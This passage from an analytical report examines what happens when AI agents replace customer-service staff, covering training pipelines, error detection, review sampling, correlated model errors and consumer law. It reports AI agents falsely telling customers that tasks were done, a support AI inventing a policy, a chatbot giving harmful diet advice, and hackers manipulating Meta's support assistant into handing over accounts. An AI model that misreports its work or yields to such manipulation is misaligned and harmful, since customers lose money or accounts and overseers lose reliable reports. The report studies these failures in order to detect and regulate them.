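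*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to this model. When AI knows about as much as first-tier workers and can work alone, it takes over routine work. The best specialists move to supporting the AI, and the most able first-tier workers become specialists. The least knowledgeable workers lose because they compete with the AI for routine work and have to take their questions to less knowledgeable specialists than before. The most knowledgeable people gain because they can apply what they know to far more cases.

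If AI instead knows as much as the specialists, it pushes some of them into routine work, while the least knowledgeable workers benefit from cheap expert help. The least knowledgeable also gain the most when AI can only advise people, although total output is lower than it would be if the AI could work alone.

An AI agent that does first-tier work and escalates what it cannot handle resembles the model's AI that works alone with a first-tier worker's knowledge. The model suggests that a company should expect to promote some of its first-tier workers to specialists, and that they may know less than its existing specialists. The company therefore has reason to test the enlarged specialist team, not just the old one.

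The model is about wages and output, however, and leaves out much of what goes wrong in customer service, including anger. In the model, workers who fail to solve a problem know it and ask for help, whereas an overconfident AI agent may close the case, so the specialist never sees it. The model also ranks all problems on a single scale of difficulty, so specialists can solve anything that a first-tier worker can, and only hard problems reach them.

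AI doesn't fit very well on a single scale of knowledge. *The Turing Valley* (2024) models two types of knowledge and assumes that solving a problem requires enough of both. People may know more of one type and AI more of the other, so neither outranks the other. Having one try problems before the other can still save time, and together they can solve some problems that neither could solve alone.

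Some escalated cases will therefore be trivial for staff, like the 700 easy contacts in the example above. Others will need both the AI agent's knowledge of the policy documents and a worker's sense of what the customer means. A worker who receives the customer's phone number but not the AI agent's notes has to start again without the benefit of that knowledge.

### AI that teaches the first tier

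Call-centre specialists have to acquire the expertise that the knowledge hierarchy model takes as given. Many presumably started with the easy calls that an AI agent would now take.

AI can speed up this learning when it assists workers instead of replacing them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who helped small American businesses with accounting and payroll software. From late 2020, some received a tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It suggested chat replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore. Its supplier had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best workers.

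The tool increased the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more, while the most skilled solved no more than before. Workers who had the tool from the start did as well after two months as others did after more than six. Managers chose who got the tool and when, so this was not a randomised experiment, but several methods of comparing each worker before and after gave similar results.

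Some of the improvement lasted when the tool was unavailable. During software failures, workers who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, and the benefit grew the longer they had used it. Only workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning showed this benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these workers learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacted. However, failures were rare and only speed could be measured during them, so the workers may have become faster without giving better service.

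The AI assistant reduced requests for a manager, which customers had made in about 6% of chats, by almost a quarter. Customers also became more polite. Among workers with less than six months' experience, the share who left fell from 25% to about 15%, although this estimate is less certain because the company may have given the tool to people it expected to stay. Specialists therefore get fewer and calmer customers when AI assists frontline workers, but when an AI agent replaces those workers, specialists get a larger share of hard cases and some customers who are already angry.

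These results are better evidence about the staff who stay than about replacement, because the workers learned from conversations that an AI agent would have handled without them. The tool saved the most time on moderately rare problems, which individual workers seldom saw but for which the software had enough examples. Escalated cases probably include many of these, so a company could give a similar assistant to the people who receive them. The company's best workers may need it least, since the most skilled workers in the study solved a slightly smaller share of problems with the tool and their customers were slightly less satisfied. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), about a separate experiment at Alibaba, also suggests that assistance can disrupt the routines of top performers.

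The best workers nevertheless followed the suggestions more often over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that these workers will then invent fewer solutions, leaving later versions of the software with less to learn from. Full replacement makes this problem larger. If no person handles delivery-charge calls, better ways to handle them can come only from the AI agent or from staff working on the cases it passes on.

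### Where the next specialists come from

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how expertise passes between generations. Beginners do routine tasks for an expert and pick up tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to write down. In the next generation, they become experts as good as the one they worked for. Because beginners have no savings and can't borrow against skills they don't yet have, they exchange their labour for this training. When machines do the routine tasks, that labour is worth less to the expert.

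In this model, automation raises output immediately but can slow later growth. Growth can slow even if the number of jobs for beginners stays the same, because the best experts need fewer beginners and the displaced beginners learn from worse experts. Automation speeds up later growth if it saves the experts so much supervision time that they take on more beginners in total.

The mechanism fits a law firm better than a call centre. New call-centre workers rarely sit beside the complaints team, and at the software company their coaching was a short weekly meeting with a manager. They learn mostly by taking calls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year, compared with a fifth in the older survey by Holman and colleagues, so companies lose much of what they teach them. Ide also discusses a 2026 model by Afrouzi and colleagues of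 how automation affects learning by doing and promotion from worker to manager, which sounds closer to the problem here.

In the earlier example, a recruit used to take 35 easy contacts and 15 hard ones a day, and could hand the worst to somebody else. After automation, a recruit would get about seven easy contacts and 24 hard ones a day, starting with the first day on the phones. Some recruits will learn faster with this workload, and others will leave.

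A company can avoid this by sending some contacts straight to recruits before the AI agent sees them. If a fifth of its 99 workers leave each year, it has to train about 20 replacements a year. If each needs 12 weeks to become proficient, about five are learning at any time. Giving each of them 50 ordinary contacts a day would take 250, or 2.5% of the total. The AI agent would have finished most of these, so sending them to recruits adds about 800 minutes of human work a day. That is roughly two and a half workers' time, or somewhat more because recruits are slow. With 60% turnover, the extra work would roughly triple.

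Sending some ordinary contacts to human staff may be worth the cost, because it maintains a supply of people who know what an ordinary call sounds like. If the company chooses these contacts at random, its staff also see problems that would have gone unnoticed if the AI agent had closed the contact. These contacts can also keep the human baseline up to date, as long as experienced workers take some of them.

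### Do skilled people get worse?

The remaining worry is that people who already have the skill will lose it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance in late 2021. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months afterwards.

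A fall of six percentage points in a few months is alarming among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 of these procedures. But the later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, and more often men, which raises it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding one were still 31% lower, although something else may have changed over the same winter. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed about the same.

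A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After allowing for differences between patients, the study found no lasting change in either group.

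That is reassuring, but with so few doctors it does not rule out a loss. For the experienced group, the 95% interval for the change in odds runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The lower end would mean finding a polyp in about 23% of examinations instead of 28%, which is nearly as large a drop as the Polish one. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.)

Other evidence suggests that doctors can learn from using AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees taught with AI later did better when they worked independently, though the study included only six doctors. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also interprets another colonoscopy study as a sign of learning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills in only one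 study, the Polish study. Experienced professionals may therefore lose some skill after using AI, but nobody has established that they generally do.

The comparison with customer service is also loose. The doctors did the same task with and without AI, and the concern was that they had stopped looking as carefully. Their situation is closer to that of workers who use an AI assistant that suggests replies. Staff who take escalations from an AI agent stop doing the easy cases and do more of the hard ones, so they may get better at the work they still do. But they could lose speed at routine work and familiarity with rarely used policies, which they need when the AI agent breaks down.

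On such a day, though, the shortage of workers would be a bigger problem than their lost skill. Even at their old speed, the 99 workers in the example could answer only about 4,950 ordinary contacts, and 10,000 customers would be trying to reach them.

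## How are errors found when no worker hears the call?

If an AI agent keeps answering calls but gets something wrong, the error can go unnoticed for much longer than an outage would, because the workers who used to take the calls were often the people who noticed such errors.

In 2026 Who Gives A Crap, a toilet paper company, emailed a subscriber about a price change and got the number of rolls wrong. When the subscriber wrote back to check, according to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*, the company's AI agent confirmed that the subscription would change from 48 rolls at $66.00 to 24 rolls at $69.50, which would have more than doubled the price per roll. In fact the subscriber would still get 48 rolls, so the price was rising by about 5%. A worker might have given the first customer the same answer, but by the tenth query would probably have asked somebody whether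 the email was right.

### Who notices

Service errors usually come to light in one of five ways, and replacing the workers affects each of them differently.

| How the error surfaces | With human workers | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| A worker notices | Workers hear every contact | Workers hear only the contacts that reach them |
| A supervisor reviews a sample | Each worker gets only a few reviews | Every review concerns the same system |
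| A customer complains | The complaint usually reaches a person | The complaint may reach the same AI agent |
| A customer comes back | A second worker may answer differently | The AI agent may repeat its first answer |
| An outsider investigates | The outsider has to test many workers | The outsider can test one system at any hour |

Supervisors who review a sample of contacts can find common faults more easily when one AI system handles them all. If 200 workers each take 50 contacts a day and supervisors review 2% of them, each worker gets one review a day. Once an AI agent takes those contacts, all 200 reviews are of the same system, so a fault that affects one contact in 20 should appear about ten times on the first day.

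Complaints reveal only the errors that customers recognise. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. About 63,000 had gone wrong, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign of a problem. Most of the conversations were a single message and a reply, which left users little room to object. In longer conversations, the share of failures with no sign from the user fell to 50%. The chatbot was also free, and customers with money at stake would presumably complain more. When Potts and Sudhof put 2,000 of the requests to newer models, far fewer replies failed, but most of the failures were still invisible.

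A customer who hears that a refund is on its way has no reason to complain until it fails to arrive. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated conversations from τ²-bench, a Sierra test for customer service agents. In the airline and retail cases, the agents failed about 22% of the time. In nearly half of those failures, or about one conversation in ten, they told the customer they had done something they had not. The share of failures that involved such a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In the telecoms cases, where the simulated customer could check the result, the share was only 3%, although those cases also differed in other ways.

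Customers sometimes uncover an error by comparing notes. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, kept getting logged out when they switched devices. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that a support agent called Sam told them this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The policy did not exist, and Sam was an AI. After users discussed the replies on Hacker News and Reddit, a founder of the company acknowledged the mistake. Programmers can find one another online unusually easily, whereas someone charged an unfair £6.95 for delivery is much less likely to look for others who paid it.

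### Who noticed Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, ran a helpline with a few paid staff and many volunteers. In 2023, after the helpline's employees voted to unionise, NEDA announced that it would close the service and promoted a chatbot called Tessa, CBS News reports. Researchers had designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. AI features added later caused it to give weight-loss advice, according to Michigan Public (2023). Critics said it recommended counting calories and aiming for a daily deficit of up to 1,000, which could be dangerous for the people most likely to use it.

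Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, made this public. Maxwell tried the chatbot and wrote that everything it suggested had contributed to that disorder. According to Fortune (2023), NEDA said it learned of the problem on a Monday night. It took Tessa down the next day, two days before the helpline was due to close. Gizmodo had also tested Tessa and found that it failed to respond to simple messages such as "I hate my body".

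Maxwell, an outsider, found the error. Complaints might never have revealed it, because someone with an eating disorder may want to know how to lose weight faster and could be satisfied with an answer that harms them. A trained volunteer would also have recognised the advice as dangerous, but none was in the conversation.

We can't infer from Tessa how often a current AI agent would give such advice, because Tessa's technology is too old. But the case shows how easily an outsider can check a chatbot. Checking the old helpline would have meant calling many volunteers, and one bad call would have been little evidence of how the next would go. NEDA was still lucky that someone with the right experience happened to try Tessa that week.

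### Hanging up and trying again

Suppose that each worker independently has a 60% chance of getting a certain rare case right. A customer who hangs up after a wrong answer and tries again, for up to three calls in all, gets the right answer with probability

1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%.

If a single AI agent takes every call and misreads a customer's case, a customer who calls three times fails to get help all three times. This is correlated error, a mistake repeated in every similar case because one system handles them all.

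An ordinary accuracy test can miss the difference between errors that vary from call to call and errors that repeat. Suppose workers have a 60% chance of getting a rare case right on each call, independent of earlier calls, while an AI agent always gets the same 60% of rare cases right and the other 40% wrong. On the first call, each service fails 400 of every 1,000 customers with a rare case. If those customers keep calling, 64 still lack a correct answer after three calls to the workers, compared with all 400 after three calls to the AI agent.

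Real services are less extreme. Workers share a script and a training course, so they make some of the same mistakes, as the shop's workers do when they follow its faulty decision tree. AI agents sometimes change their answers, as they did with the disputed return requests. Customers also give up, and if half of those who get a wrong answer don't call again, the workers' eventual success rate is about 74%. One Cursor customer told Goldman that support had sent the same canned response several times without solving a problem, and that she had stopped using the product.

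Disagreement between workers also leaves evidence of possible errors. If one worker refuses a refund and another grants it the next day, the two records conflict, and a reviewer may ask why. An AI agent that refuses both times leaves a consistent record, so the refusal looks like company policy.

Anyone who finds a weakness in a single system can also keep exploiting it. In 2026 hackers repeatedly tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts (Whittaker, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, 2026). Meta confirmed that the attacks had potentially compromised 20,225 accounts, according to Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026), which says the fault lasted six weeks, though Whittaker describes the abuse as lasting months. A careless worker could also hand over an account, but hackers would have to find another careless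 worker to get the next one.

### One fix for every customer

The same uniformity makes errors easier to correct. Who Gives A Crap says it shut down its AI agent as soon as somebody flagged the mistake. The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths removed part of its agent's script after customer feedback, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Getting several hundred workers to change what they say takes longer, and some will carry on as before.

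A company can also search every conversation. Once Who Gives A Crap knew about the typo, it could in principle find and write to every customer the agent had given the wrong figure, including those who never complained. Software can transcribe and search workers' calls too, but it can't recover what nobody said aloud, such as why a worker recorded a delivery charge as a system error.

Whether a quick correction outweighs the correlated error depends on how soon somebody finds the error. Suppose 100 customers a week have a problem that workers get wrong 40% of the time and the AI agent always gets wrong. If nobody notices the workers' mistakes, they fail 2,080 customers in a year. The AI agent fails 100 a week until the company corrects it, so it fails fewer customers over the year if the correction comes within about 21 weeks. That comparison may be reasonable for a delivery charge, but 21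 weeks is far too long if the mistake can kill someone.

Updating a single system can introduce errors as easily as it removes them. Tessa began giving weight-loss advice because of a later addition, so a company needs to monitor its system most closely just after an update.

### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

A company might use a second supplier's model to handle repeat contacts or check the first model's answers. This reduces correlated error less than the company might expect, because models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes.

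Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On another set, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, as did more accurate models, even across companies. Switching to more accurate models may therefore reduce a company's errors but increase the overlap among those that remain.

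The overlap matters when one model checks another. Suppose two models judge the same false statements, for example that certain customers are not entitled to refunds they are in fact owed. If the models wrongly accept shares *p₁* and *p₂* of the statements, then the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. If each model accepts 10% of 1,000 false statements and their errors are independent, they both accept ten. At a correlation of 0.36, they both accept about 42, and at 0.26 about 33.

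Those two correlations are averages, one for pairs of models from the same family and one for pairs from different families. Gorbett and colleagues measured them using a simple classifier to read the models' internal activity. Pairing different families did not reliably reduce false agreement, where both models miss the same error. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with that classifier but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The checker's accuracy mattered more than its family. The tests used isolated factual claims and open-weight models, so the figures for service conversations could be quite different.

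Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent judges. With φ at 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

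Panels of models can still be useful. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), a paper on content moderation, a majority vote of three models came close to a single trained reviewer, and had fewer false alarms or more correct detections than its members alone. That task had written policies and experts to settle disputed answers. A company should test a second model on its own known failures before paying for it as a safeguard.

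### Reviewing one contact in fifty

Suppose an AI agent handles 50,000 contacts a day and makes a serious mistake in one of every 10,000, or five a day. That rate would just meet the limit used earlier as an example for pre-launch testing, but the agent would still fail about 1,800 people a year. If reviewers check a random 2% of contacts, or 1,000 a day, they should expect to see their first failure after about ten days, by which time the agent will have failed about 50 customers.

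The figure of 50 depends only on the share of contacts reviewed. If reviewers check a share *s* of contacts, an average of 1/*s* failures will have occurred by the time they see one. The failure rate and the volume of contacts affect only how long that takes. A service with 1,000 contacts a day would also have about 50 failures before its reviewers saw one, but that would take 500 days.

Ten days is also an average. The chance that the reviewers have seen none of the first *F* failures is 0.98^F, which falls below 5% after 149 failures, or 30 days. If the reviewers recognise only 60% of the failures in their sample, the average rises to 83 failures, or almost 17 days, and they may then dismiss the first one as a fluke.

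Few services could afford to review many more calls by hand. *LogiDebrief* (2025) reports that an American emergency call centre reviews 3.32% of its calls, and that each review takes 11.5 minutes on average. At that rate, 1,000 reviews a day would keep 24 people busy full time. Samples were just as poor at finding rare errors when people answered the phones, but a worker then heard every call, including those that were never reviewed.

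The reviewers can find many more failures if they don't choose every contact at random. Suppose software flags 2,500 of the day's contacts, perhaps because the customer sounded confused or the agent changed its answer, and those contacts include three of the five failures. If the reviewers spend 800 of their 1,000 reviews on flagged contacts, they can expect to see almost one failure a day instead of one every ten days. They should spend the other 200 on a random sample of the remaining contacts, because the software will not flag kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

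### Letting software review everything

A language model can review all 50,000 conversations. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* that their current ratings would cost roughly a hundred times as much if people did them instead of a model. The authors work at Salesforce, which uses such ratings for a customer support voice agent.

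Models often agree with human raters about as well as the raters agree with each other. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), two experts rated conversations for skills such as conflict resolution. Their agreement score was 0.45 to 0.64, where zero is chance and one is perfect, and a model's agreement with them was similar. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), GPT-5.4 ranked third among six sources for how closely its ratings of clinicians' communication followed the others' consensus, and it had the smallest average error.

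An automated reviewer's agreement with people proves little if the people barely agree with each other. Sayyad and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with three people who rated 209 recordings for eight qualities of sound and speech. On six of the qualities, Gemini's rating was within one point of the people's average, on a five-point scale, for at least 60% of recordings. Most of the average ratings were above four, however, so a reviewer who rated everything as good would also have agreed often. The three people's rankings of the recordings hardly matched. None of the eight ratings measured whether the voice agent had given the right answer.

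The researchers also distorted eight recordings by cutting off the peaks of the sound wave. People lowered their clarity ratings for all eight, but Gemini lowered none of its ratings. A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated several qualities much lower than people did. A company that changes its automated reviewer could therefore see its ratings drop suddenly even if its service hasn't changed.

A model that disagrees with people may still be right. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert compared people's and models' classifications of teachers' messages without knowing which were which, and preferred the people's only 51.5% of the time. In some categories, the people agreed with each other but the expert sided with the model. A company should have experts settle a sample of disagreements instead of treating its supervisors' ratings as correct.

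### Confident failures and false alarms

Catching agents that falsely claim success is a harder test for an automated reviewer, and each case has a correct answer. Advani asked five models to judge whether simulated customer service agents had completed their tasks. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught only 13% of the false successes when allowed to flag 10% of conversations. Telling the models exactly what the agent should have done did not help. They tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work.

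A much simpler program, trained on the wording of known successes and failures, caught 72% at the same flag rate, although half of its flags were false alarms. Because it depended on familiar wording, it did considerably worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. All five judges are now well behind the best models, so a current model might do better. But a company can check its payment records every time an agent promises a refund, instead of inferring from the conversation whether the refund went through. That check would still miss a refund that was paid to the wrong person or one that the agent wrongly refused.

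When real cases are rare, most flags will be false alarms, as in the earlier NatWest example. With five failures in 50,000 daily contacts, a program that caught the same share as Advani's and flagged the same 10% would produce 5,000 flags a day, of which three or four would be real. The 24 reviewers could check only a fifth of these flags. Even so, they would find a failure about every day and a half, compared with every ten days from a random sample. If the program wrongly flagged only 1% of contacts, they could check each day's flags in about half a day.

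Automated reviewers can also be unfair. In one conversation from *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), a model reversed its verdict when only the worker's name changed. A company that uses a model to compare an AI agent with its staff should remove names and anything else that reveals who handled the contact.

People still need to try the service themselves. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI agent system with 4,286 automated tests, nearly all of which kept passing while the system failed unnoticed. The most productive way to find these failures was for a person to look at the product as a user would. A language model that reviewed the previous day's output also found real faults, including a fabrication, but it had two bugs of its own. This is one system's history, and it covers only failures that the tests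 missed, but it is still a good reason to have staff regularly pose as customers, especially staff who know what a good answer sounds like.

### When people notice and nothing happens

Frontline workers can hear a warning and fail to pass it on. In September 2025, a botched network upgrade at Optus, an Australian phone company, stopped 455 of 605 emergency calls from connecting. Five people told its call centre that their emergency calls weren't working, but their reports were not escalated, according to AAP. The independent review quoted in The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure* explains that nobody had told the workers about an outage, so they looked for a fault in the caller's phone or the local network. Optus and its contractor took about 13 hours to learn of the problem. Software that searched every contact might have linked five such reports sooner than workers who each knew only about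 their own calls.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, workers did understand the problem and reported it. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated calculation to claim back welfare payments. It took a person's annual pay from tax office records, averaged it over the year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose somebody earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and spent the other half on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Their average for the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. According to the Canberra Times, recipients then had to prove that the debts were wrong, often with evidence that was impossible to collect.

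Employees of Centrelink, the welfare agency, told a Royal Commission, which reported in 2023, that they had seen the problem early. According to Riotact (2023), one former employee wrote that colleagues had noticed "from day one" that the averaging was unfair and illegal, and that managers had told them very strongly not to raise it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, and retired in 2017 with the scheme still running. Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions, called the way the debts arose "bizarre or magical". The commission heard that staff who raised concerns were told "over and over" that the system was working as intended, Bannister reports in *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*.

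The public service commissioner later found that Kathryn Campbell, who had run the department responsible, had not responded sufficiently to whistleblowers' complaints and had created a culture that prevented scrutiny of the scheme (The New Daily, 2024). More sampling or better software would not have solved these problems. A company that relies on automated flags also needs to give someone the authority to switch the AI agent off, and to ensure that person doesn't lose a bonus for using it.

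The Centrelink workers' warnings were still useful later, because the workers could tell the commission what they had seen and whom they had told. If an AI agent had handled the customers' calls and disputes as well as the debts, the department might have kept a complete record of every conversation, but Taylor and Baker would have had nothing to report.

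## What do laws and regulators already require?

Spain's customer service law, the European Union's rules on selling financial services and the UK's Consumer Duty all affect how a company can use an AI agent to answer its customers, but none requires the agent to be as accurate as the staff it replaces. The law may instead give customers a right to reach a person, require the company to give them good outcomes, or make it liable for wrong answers. Where the law reserves a job for licensed professionals, a regulator may let an AI take it over in stages.

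### A right to reach a person

Spain's customer service law, *Ley 10/2025* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025), took effect in December 2025, but companies have until December 28, 2026 to comply, according to KPMG (2026). *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), on financial services sold at a distance, has applied since June 19, 2026, through each member state's own legislation.

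The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) is still a bill. Two senators introduced it in July 2025, and it went to a committee. The page *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* on WTFVote, an unofficial tracker, showed no further action by June 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless it becomes law first.

| | Spain | EU directive | US bill |
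|---|---|---|---|
| When can the customer ask for a person? | At any point | Before signing a contract, and afterwards in "justified cases" | At any point |
| How long may the wait be? | Under three minutes "on average" for 95% of requests | No limit | The transfer must be immediate |
| Must the person have training? | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Must the person have authority to decide? | Not specified, but the customer can ask for a supervisor | Not specified | Not specified |

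Under the Spanish law, an AI agent can take every call first, but it can't be the only way to get help. The main menu has to include the option of a person, and the company may not cut callers off because they have waited too long. The law covers utilities, passenger transport and postal services of any size. It also covers other companies that sell to consumers if they have at least 250 workers, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. (Banks and phone companies follow their own sector's rules first.)

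The three-minute limit is ambiguous. It could mean that 95% of customers must each wait less than three minutes, or that the quickest 95% must wait less than three minutes on average. Suppose 1,000 customers ask for a person, of whom 700 wait one minute, 250 wait eight minutes and 50 wait an hour. The company fails on the first reading, because only 70% waited less than three minutes, but passes on the second, because the quickest 950 waited about 2.8 minutes on average. The article on waiting times also has no rule for counting customers who give up.

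The law requires suitable training for staff and for the people who design and manage the automated systems. Companies generally have 15 working days to resolve a complaint and five days to answer one about a wrong charge. If they refuse a request, they must answer every point the customer raised and give their reasons.

An accredited auditor must normally check a company's service figures every year. The audit allows an error of up to 5% in each figure, so a company that answered 91% of requests in time could report 95%. It also focuses on whether the company measures its service properly, so a fast and well-documented AI agent could pass while giving wrong answers.

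No article requires the person who answers to have authority over the case. But a dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor or a quality department, which must take over during the same call or, if that would take more than three minutes, call back the same working day. The service as a whole must also let customers obtain any refund the law entitles them to. A customer disputing a delivery charge could therefore go from a worker with a £5 allowance to a supervisor, but the supervisor could still refuse a refund that was fair but not legally required.

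The EU directive is much narrower, because it is meant to help people understand a financial contract before they sign it. If the seller uses a chatbot or a similar tool, the customer can insist on talking to a person, free of charge and during business hours. After signing, the customer has this right only in "justified cases", and the European Parliament and Council give examples such as renewing a contract or running into major difficulties. Where EU rules for a particular product already cover explanations, as those for mortgages, investments and insurance do, those rules apply instead. The directive may not help a bank customer who wants to dispute a card payment.

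The American bill would apply to nearly every business that communicates with consumers. Companies would have to disclose at the start of a contact that they were using AI, and transfer anyone who asked to a person in the United States. The bill would set no standard for that person's skill or training. Each company would also have to certify to the Federal Trade Commission every year whether it had complied.

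Some American states already require companies to disclose their use of chatbots in some cases. A California law in force since 2019 and a Maine law from 2025 restrict companies from passing off a chatbot as a person in certain commercial dealings, but neither gives customers a right to reach a human.

### A duty about outcomes

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) lets financial firms decide whether people or AI answer customers' calls. Its Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. They must also monitor customers' outcomes and look for groups that do worse than others. In 2025 the FCA said it did not plan extra rules for AI, because existing ones such as the Duty already applied.

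Monitoring results by customer group can reveal harm that an average hides. Suppose a bank's staff solve 85% of ordinary customers' problems and 80% of vulnerable customers' problems. An AI agent raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to 65%. If a fifth of customers are vulnerable, the overall rate rises from 84% to 85%, and a bank that looked only at the average would approve the agent. Under the Duty, the bank should notice the 15-point fall among vulnerable customers and address it.

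A bank can measure its results for vulnerable customers only if it knows who they are. The FCA defines them as people whose circumstances, such as illness or bereavement, make them especially susceptible to harm, and in its 2021 guidance it expects frontline staff to be able to recognise the signs. When an AI agent handles the first contact, it has to recognise those signs instead. If it misses a bereaved customer and then handles the case badly, the bank will record the failure under its ordinary customers. The agent's worst mistakes could therefore make its results for vulnerable customers look better. To find these mistakes, the bank needs information from a source other than the agent, such as a sample of conversations reviewed by trained staff.

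The Duty comes closer to testing whether the service works than a right to reach a person does, but it sets no threshold, so two banks could choose very different ones and both believe they comply. Customers can't sue a firm just for breaching the Duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

### Liability for wrong answers

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes part of the answer, in which the chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that nobody could claim the fare after travelling. Moffatt bought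 two flights for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. This means the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, carelessly gave misleading information, and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

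The *Moffatt* decision carries limited legal weight. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024). Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as a small extension of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Still, the principle that a company is responsible for its chatbot's answers is hard to dispute, because a company that could disown those answers would have a strong incentive to leave awkward ones to the chatbot.

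The tribunal held Air Canada to a standard of reasonable care, which does not require a chatbot to be right every time. The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not have to decide how much testing would have been enough. A company with records of a proper test against its human staff might have a better defence, even after a wrong answer, but nobody can yet say what accuracy a court would accept.

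Liability is a weak deterrent when losses are small. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to 1,000 customers, each of whom loses $650, and one in 100 goes to a tribunal and wins $812. The customers lose $650,000 in total, and the company pays out $8,120. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, which many customers would not think to do, and waited 15 months for a decision. Larger losses are more likely to lead to claims, but compensation is a poor remedy for a missed medical emergency.

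### What if the person can't help?

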